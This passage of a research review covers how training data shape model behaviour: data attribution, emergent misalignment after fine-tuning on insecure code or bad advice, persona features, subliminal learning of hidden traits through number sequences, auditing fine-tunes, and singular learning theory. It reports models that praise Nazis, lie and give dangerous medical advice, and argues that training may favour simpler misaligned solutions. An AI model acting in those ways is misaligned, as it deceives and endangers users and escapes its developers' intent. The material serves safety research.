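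One test prompt was a question about how to get revenge, and the model's answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence is no faster than the usual method, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. Ignoring curvature and several other terms gives much faster approximations. The simplest, Vector Filter, measures how strongly the concept is present while the model processes each training example, and took 57 seconds. It often worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test conversations, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, where the connection to evil is far less obvious. The full calculation was more reliable there,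 which is useful because people reading the data are least likely to anticipate this kind of generalisation.

Vector Filter was the best method on a real dataset of conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

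Researchers still have to choose a concept and find a direction for it. As with the causal tests of Huang and colleagues, they can't use this method to search for the source of a behaviour they haven't thought of.

### Which data produced an attention head?

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies influence functions to a single component, such as an induction head. It replaces the output f with a measure of how well the component performs its function, and computes the gradients and the Hessian over only that component's weights.

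They studied four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads appear. They ranked all the training samples from that period by influence, then repeated that part of training with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated, tracking how closely each head's attention followed the induction pattern. Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen samples had little effect.

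Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of circuits, but in these small models the estimates identified data that changed when circuits formed. Chen and colleagues also ranked samples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models.

Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and apparently meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This fits what an induction head does and agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding about bursty data. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others.

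However, the altered models eventually reached similar head scores. Induction heads continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the samples in the period. Particular samples affected when the heads formed, but whether they formed at all seems to depend on a pattern found throughout the data. A list of the most influential documents could easily mislead readers into thinking that the model would have turned out differently without them.

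Interventions that strengthened the induction heads also improved in-context learning, and those that weakened the heads made it worse. In-context learning was measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. This adds to the ablation evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it is not conclusive. Repetitive text could also train other components that help, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes.

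Finally, they asked a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to training raised the induction score in all four models:

| Model size | Without added text | With added text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
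| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Text based on the largest model's own influential samples raised its score by only 2.6%. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

The method also counts only a sample's direct effect on the head's own weights, so a sample that mainly improves the earlier head in the induction circuit can help the circuit without ranking highly. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but this would make it hard to tell which of the two heads a sample had affected.

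## Why is reading the training data not enough?

Attribution methods start from a behaviour that someone has already observed. Predicting the behaviour from the data in advance is harder. In several well-studied cases, someone who had read every training example would still have made the wrong prediction, because the result also depended on the model being trained.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as a reader of the dataset would expect, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This was the original example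 of emergent misalignment, the effect that Kowal and colleagues later traced to particular training examples.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because their results were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

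Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | User's request | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment in the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The first and third datasets contain identical answers, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious. Someone reading the data could see that the requests differ, but would also have to guess that this difference affects answers about medicine or history.

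Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control dataset. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the training requests. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, the educational requests seem to have limited the misalignment to prompts like those in training without preventing it.

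The result also varies with the model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on the secure and insecure datasets with two seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure data with both seeds. Three others were more misaligned with only one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since it reports that alignment fell in all four of the large models tested.

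In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding skill before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any wider misalignment. A developer who stopped training early could therefore get a very different model from the same dataset.

### Why does the misalignment spread?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and proceeded as follows:

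1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and found the features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each of the top 1,000 features to the original model's activations and kept those that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the remaining features from the activations of misaligned models, which made the answers less misaligned.
4. They examined the texts that activate each feature most.

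The most effective feature appeared to represent a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and sometimes became active before their behavioural tests detected misalignment. On this account, GPT-4o learned about malicious characters in pretraining, and the narrow fine-tuning strengthened one of them. Bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect to insecure code. So did rewarding a different OpenAI model for bad answers in reinforcement learning, although a reward contains much less information than an example answer. Someone reading the insecure code would not know that the model already had such a feature, or that this data would strengthen it.

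*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice from the same fields. In an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%.

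They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as instructions and responses. A filter based only on sinister subject matter would have treated the two datasets alike.

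Machine-written phrasing could explain that difference, but the question-and-answer format may matter more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), training on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum also caused broad misalignment. The effect was stronger with the most down-voted answers, but even the most up-voted ones caused it, which few people reading them would have predicted.

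A rival explanation relies more on similarity to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to that average tended to receive more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

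That number is somewhat inflated, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer. Individual answers are probably harder to predict. Distance also failed to predict how paraphrasing a question would change the answer. But they could compute the distance before fine-tuning, using both the data and the original model. Zhang and colleagues similarly used the activations for each test prompt, which explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

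Li, Dai and colleagues argue that their results count against the persona account. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.08, but this is weak evidence because the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. Stronger evidence comes from a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own "misalignment direction" from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

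This is a problem for the idea that every dataset strengthens the same evil character. It is less of a problem if models have several harmful characters, and Vetter and colleagues found features that produced quite different kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

Even the length of the training answers can affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, largely because the aligned and misaligned answers differed in length. Once the lengths were equal, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A person checking the data for harmful content would be unlikely to check for a difference in length.

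### A preference hidden in numbers

With insecure code, a reader can at least see that something is wrong with the data. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data in which a reader would find nothing suspicious, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses the same basic procedure:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats."
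2. They ask the teacher for sequences of numbers and filter out anything that refers to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these exchanges.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

The student names cats more often, even though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer when the teacher and student came from independently initialised models. Their theory suggests why a shared initialisation helps.

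Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights w₀, and that training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Take any unrelated input x, and let g = ∇f(x; w₀) be the slope of the output on x. The teacher's output on x changes by about g·d. If the student now takes one gradient step towards the teacher's new output, using half the squared error as its loss, its weights move by

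s = η(g·d)g.

The overlap between the two movements is

s·d = η(g·d)²,

which can't be negative. If d was a gradient step that reduced some loss on the trait, a small enough step s will reduce that loss too, unless g·d is zero. The input x need not have anything to do with the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar argument using kernels. The teacher and student start with the same weights and therefore the same gradients, which link the unrelated outputs to the trait.

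A student with different starting weights has a different slope, so its step may lead away from the trait. Consider a toy model with two weights, whose output on the number task is θ₁θ₂ and whose preference for cats is θ₁. Training on cats raises the teacher's θ₁ from 1 to 1.1, which also raises its number output to 1.1. Two students then train to match that number output:

| Model | Starting weights | Number output | Preference for cats |
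|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 1) | 1 → 1.1 | 1 → 1.1 |
| Student with the same start | (1, 1) | 1 → 1.1 | 1 → 1.05 |
| Student with a different start | (−1, −1) | 1 → 1.1 | −1 → −1.05 |

The two students begin with the same number output and receive the same data, but their preferences for cats move in opposite directions. A reader could not tell from the numbers which student will come to prefer cats.

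The theory covers one small step and guarantees a direction, not a large effect. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found such transfer in small models, though it was usually much weaker. They compared students with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the results were:

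| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences even passed between Pythia models and the differently designed OLMo models. A shared start is therefore a strong advantage but not a requirement.

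The numbers carry some of the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Someone who counted the numbers might notice that some were unusually common, but they would still need the model to find out that this pattern favours elephants, for instance.

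### The same data with different seeds

In the insecure code and number experiments, someone who reads only the training data does not know the model's starting point. Knowing a pretrained model's starting weights may still not be enough to predict the result, because the random seed also matters, as it did for the speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained.

In an early demonstration, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained weights and data, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier changed. On familiar kinds of example, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

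They then tested sentences that swap subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The lowest-scoring runs apparently relied on shared words to predict that one sentence followed from the other, a shortcut that works well enough on the training data.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about these 100 models. Those that made some use of syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Different parentheses networks also learned different rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* reports that in the unstable runs of the question-forming task, accuracy on new sentences fluctuated while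 accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady.

The training data can still change how likely each outcome is. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a half-billion-parameter language model, randomised its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained every version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored close to zero on a multiple-choice exam. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 performed at about the guessing level or better. With enough repeated runs at 10%, someone could have predicted the split, but not which group the next run would fall into.

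Training examples also interact, as A and C did in the influence calculation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of other data.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If we can't tell from the data what a model has learned, comparing the model before and after training may help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this comparison reveals, using 33 fine-tuned models based on seven originals with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences.

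They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across passages. They interpreted this average in two ways. One method converts it into the words it makes most likely. The other adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. When they used the second method on the cat model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

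To test whether such clues are useful, they gave the clues to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
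| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

How much this adds to reading the data depends on the case. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the favoured words included "stocks" and "investments", which would not surprise anyone with the dataset. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably detected the bad training data or strange behaviour in three of the six emergent misalignment models. The cat model is more impressive because the agent found a preference that a reader could not have found in the numbers. However, it was the only model of its kind in the study.

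*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports that result with a different method. It compares the changes in a student's weights with directions for particular words, computed from the original model, and identifies the acquired trait without access to the training data.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this on three models by replacing the relevant part of the activations with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three and lowered it on ordinary text in two.

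They also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, though only for models that were learning false facts. Even one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, but in the other two models this effect was much smaller than the weakening of the trace. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning had little effect. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace, so the method works best on narrowly trained models like those built for research.

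## When several solutions fit the data, what decides between them?

Comparing a model before and after training can show what it learned, but not why training led to that solution when others fit the data just as well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains this for an idealised kind of learning. In this theory, a solution is more probable if it fits the data well, and also if many nearby settings of the weights fit almost as well.

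### The posterior and the local learning coefficient

The idealised learner uses Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. After n examples with average loss Lₙ(w), it has a posterior,

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct output. Weights with a low loss gain probability, and the effect grows with n. The prior plays much the same role as the random starting weights in gradient descent.

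To compare two solutions, we add up the posterior over all the weights near each one. The total depends on how quickly the loss rises as we move away from the solution. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast this volume shrinks as we halve ε:

λ = −log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

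This makes vol(ε) roughly proportional to ε^λ. Here are some simple cases:

| Loss near the solution | Weights with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | A strip with area proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a much smaller λ, because many changes to their weights barely affect the loss. In this theory, a simpler solution is one with a smaller λ, not one with fewer weights (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

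The LLC also depends on the training distribution. In the linear regression example, the third feature was always zero, so only two weights affected the loss and the solution (1, 2, 0) had λ = 1. Suppose we add inputs in which the third feature varies, with targets that (1, 2, 0) still fits exactly. The solution and its loss stay the same, but the third weight now affects the loss and λ rises to 3/2. New data can therefore make a solution less probable without making it less accurate, so we can use data to influence the choice between two rules that both fit.

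### The free energy

Most of the posterior near a solution comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's, because exp(−nLₙ) becomes small beyond that. The volume of those weights is roughly n^(−λ), and each contributes about exp(−nL), where L is the solution's loss. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The logarithm is natural. Watanabe proved a more precise version with further terms that grow more slowly. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

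Now let A be a simple solution and B a more complex one. Subtracting their free energies gives

log[p(A)/p(B)] ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log n − n(L_A − L_B).

If the losses are equal, the second term vanishes and the odds in favour of A are n^(λ_B − λ_A). If A's LLC is lower than B's by 1, then with a thousand examples A is a thousand times as probable as B.

If A has the higher loss, it is still more probable as long as

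n / log n < (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

The left side grows with n, so B overtakes A eventually. With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right side is 1,000, and the crossover comes at about 9,100 examples:

| Examples | Advantage of A from simplicity (10 log n) | Advantage of B from lower loss (0.01n) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10 | Over 10²⁵ to 1 for A |
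| 8,000 | 89.9 | 80 | 19,000 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Even |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 100 | 2,700 to 1 for B |

Researchers call this a phase transition because the odds change abruptly. The exact crossover is less certain than it appears in the table, because the formula leaves out the smaller terms. If those terms favoured A by a constant 10, the crossover would move to about 10,200 examples.

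Under the theory, a Bayesian learner that can fit the true distribution also has an expected error of about λ/n on new examples from that distribution, so simpler solutions generalise better within it. In the parentheses task, λ can help predict whether Equal-Count or Nested is more probable, but a low λ is not evidence that a rule is the one the developer wanted.

### A general solution that gives way to memorising

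*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tests this trade-off on the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues, where a transformer can either memorise its training tasks or use ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights, varying the number of training tasks.

With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression, and their loss on new tasks fell. Later in training they moved to memorising, and that loss rose again. With very few tasks they went directly to memorising, and with 362 or more they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

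As the number of tasks increases, memorising's advantage over ridge regression in training loss shrinks, and its added complexity grows because the network has to store more. Both changes delay the crossover to memorising. On this account, the networks with intermediate numbers of tasks reach the crossover during training, but those with many tasks don't.

To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the finished networks. They took noisy gradient steps near the trained weights and measured how much higher the loss was, on average, than at those weights. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of ridge regression at around the number where networks began to visit ridge regression first. But the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which they had not expected. The networks may have memorised the tasks only approximately.

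The theory also implies that memorising should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, but this didn't happen above the threshold, and Carroll and colleagues couldn't establish why. The model might have had too little capacity or training, or gradient descent might differ from Bayesian inference in some way that matters here.

Grokking raises a similar problem. The modular addition network first memorised its training pairs and later found a general algorithm that is presumably simpler. If the two solutions have equal loss, the main terms of the free energy favour the simpler one from the start, so they can't explain why the network memorised first. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms could allow a transition from the more complex solution to the simpler one.

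### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

The main gap in the theory is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference. The Bayesian posterior takes every setting of the weights into account, while gradient descent follows one path and can get stuck. The two may favour the same solutions, but Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis, not a theorem.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small batches of examples). They trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. They then estimated how often a Bayesian learner would produce each pattern of labels. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, the same few tens made up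 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training, in how a network's design maps weights to functions. They also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and settings such as batch size.

Their estimate of the posterior relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that this doesn't cover practical networks, and sampled finite ones directly. They drew weights at random until they had 2,000 networks that correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks averaged about 83% on test images. Networks trained by gradient descent averaged 96.3% with standard starting weights.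 They averaged only 83.6% with the poorly scaled starting weights used in an earlier study, which had found little difference between the two methods. Wider networks did better when trained by gradient descent but not when sampled at random, which suggests that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own.

Sixteen images is a tiny training set. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a more efficient sampling method to study sets of up to 600, with networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Here are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

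| Training images | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues found that the gap generally shrinks with more data, and suggest that this reconciles the earlier results. That is plausible, but the table supports it less well if we compare errors. The randomly sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600.

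These experiments compare accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't directly test which of two equally accurate rules a network will learn. The 100 BERT runs are more relevant, since they used the same data and had similar test scores but ended in separate basins. A Bayesian learner with thousands of examples would rarely split between basins like this, because even a small difference in LLC would strongly favour one of them. The BERT results look more like the product of a process that settles in one of the basins that are easy to reach.

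*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise, and finds that the noise pulls the weights towards more degenerate solutions, which singular learning theory favours. Without noise, training can remain in a poor solution indefinitely. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports agreement between a Bayesian theory and trained networks, but only after filtering out the runs that got stuck.

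Many researchers now use the theory in a more limited way. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, takes the weights that gradient descent has reached and treats their neighbourhood as a small Bayesian model. This approach doesn't require training to sample from the whole posterior, but it doesn't explain why training reached that neighbourhood.

### A rival account based on the training objective

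In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) explain the choice between solutions in invariant learning without comparing volumes of weights. The training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. A stable feature predicts the answer in all of them, while a shortcut depends on conditions that may change. The developer adds a penalty that discourages the model from relying on features whose relation to the answer varies between environments.

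Their simplest model gives each feature a coefficient wθ, the same product of two weights that illustrated feature learning. Near zero, its objective has the same mathematical form as Landau's theory of how a magnet gains or loses its magnetisation. The model keeps a feature only if

a² > μ(μ + sγ),

where a is how strongly the feature predicts the answer, γ is how much it varies between environments, μ is the weight decay and s is the strength of the penalty. Suppose μ = 0.1. A shortcut with a = 0.6 and γ = 1 disappears once s exceeds 3.5. A stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 survives until s reaches 24. At any strength in between, the model drops the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, even though the shortcut is the better predictor on the training data.

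This formula is exact for the simple model, and experiments closely matched it. In small nonlinear networks, the general pattern held but the thresholds changed. Some popular penalties lack the term that produces a threshold, so they shrink a shortcut but never remove it.

The account is more practical than singular learning theory for a developer who has data from several environments and can choose the penalty. It is less useful for underspecification, because if a shortcut works equally well in every training environment, γ = 0 and the penalty has no effect on it. Equal-Count and Nested are an example, since both are perfect on every permitted string, however we divide the strings into environments.

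### Correct data can still produce the wrong solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the free energy to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. They argue that when the intended solution and a wrong one have equal loss, adding data until the intended behaviour has the lowest loss may not be enough to solve the problem.

The intended behaviour (solution B) probably includes many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, so it may have a high LLC. A cruder strategy (solution A) that complies on most training inputs would have a slightly higher loss but could be much simpler. Until the crossover, a Bayesian learner will favour A, even though the data correctly specify B. If gradient descent behaves similarly, training could pass through A or stop there.

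According to the theory, enough data will fix this, but the amount may be large if the wrong solution rarely fails. Suppose it fails on one training example in 10,000, and each failure adds 1 to the loss on that example. The loss gap is then 0.0001, and with the same complexity gap of 10, the crossover comes at about 1.4 million examples instead of 9,100. A developer who knew about the failures could include more of them and widen the loss gap. This is harder when the failures are unknown, as with the strings missing from the parentheses task.

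In Carroll and colleagues' networks, training can reach a simpler solution before the one with the lowest loss, although there the simpler solution generalised better to new tasks. The argument therefore describes a real possibility, but it includes no estimate of how much aligned and misaligned solutions differ in complexity in a large language model, so we can't tell from it how likely this kind of failure is.

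Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure. One objection they consider is that empirical methods are enough, since developers have made enormous progress by trying things and testing the results, with almost no theory of generalisation. They reply that theory becomes necessary when people push a technology beyond its normal conditions. Early engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents prompted government investigations, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics.

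The comparison supports having some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. Better testing could also remove much of the need for a theory, since researchers can often expose a wrong rule by testing on unusual inputs. But they have to think of those inputs first, which gets harder as people use AI systems in more unfamiliar situations.

The other objection is that such understanding is out of reach, so the effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have already found rich structure in language models, and that scientists once thought the interior of the stars was inaccessible. They admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable. The evidence from sparse autoencoders looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because their features depend so much on the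 data used to find them. It also concerns only the link from structure to behaviour, while the argument also relies on the link from data to structure.

### When the model shapes its own data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty. The basic theory assumes that every example comes from the same fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, however, a model acts, receives rewards and learns from the results, so its own behaviour determines what data it sees.

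Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They replace the loss with regret, the amount by which the expected reward of a policy (the model's rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best possible. They also reweight past experience when they evaluate a new policy, so a sequence of actions counts double if it is twice as likely under the new policy as under the one that produced it. They then prove that the free energy is again about nG + λ log n, where G is the regret. The proof requires that no possible sequence of actions earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point, which holds in a world without chance events if the network can represent an optimal policy.

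They tested the prediction on a network that controls a mouse searching for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was equally likely to be in any square in 60% of episodes and always in the top-left corner in the rest. The networks typically learned in three stages, and at each transition the regret fell sharply while the LLC rose:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimated LLC |
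|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

This is a small example of what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear. The rewards correctly specify that the mouse should go to the cheese, but if training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner. The averages come from 25 networks. Elliott and colleagues chose the training settings that most often produced both transitions, and with some other settings, networks skipped the second stage.

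During the third stage, the estimated LLC gradually fell although the behaviour hardly changed. The LLC therefore describes how complex a particular implementation in the weights is, rather than how complex the behaviour is. Training can later find a simpler implementation of the same behaviour.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same preference for simpler solutions could lead an agent trained in many environments to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit may be simpler than a separate strategy for each. The mouse experiment doesn't test this idea.

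The theory also takes as given the sequence of policies that gathered the data, so it leaves out part of the feedback between behaviour and data. A mouse that moves only up and left learns nothing about what happens when it moves right. Reweighting can't supply the missing experience, because the data includes only actions that the earlier policies took.

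## How does a model's internal structure respond to a change in the data?

In singular learning theory, data influence what a learner finds by changing its posterior over weights. A susceptibility measures how quickly some property of that posterior changes as the data change. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) took the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes as an external magnetic field gets stronger. For a neural network, the training distribution takes the place of the field.

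### From a data shift to a covariance

An observable is any number ψ(w) that we can compute from the weights w, such as the loss on one document or a measure of how an attention head behaves. It takes the place of the magnetisation. We write ⟨ψ⟩ for the average of ψ over the posterior.

Now replace a small fraction h of the training distribution P with another distribution P′, such as computer code. The loss at w changes from L(w) to L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on P′ minus the loss on P. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average responds, divided by the number of examples n:

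χ = (1/n) d⟨ψ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

The shift multiplies the posterior probability of each w by exp(−nhΔL(w)), after which we rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new average is therefore

⟨ψ⟩ₕ = ⟨ψ exp(−nhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nhΔL)⟩,

where both averages on the right use the original posterior. By the quotient rule, the derivative at h = 0 is −n⟨ψΔL⟩ + n⟨ψ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing by n gives

χ = −(⟨ψΔL⟩ − ⟨ψ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(ψ, ΔL).

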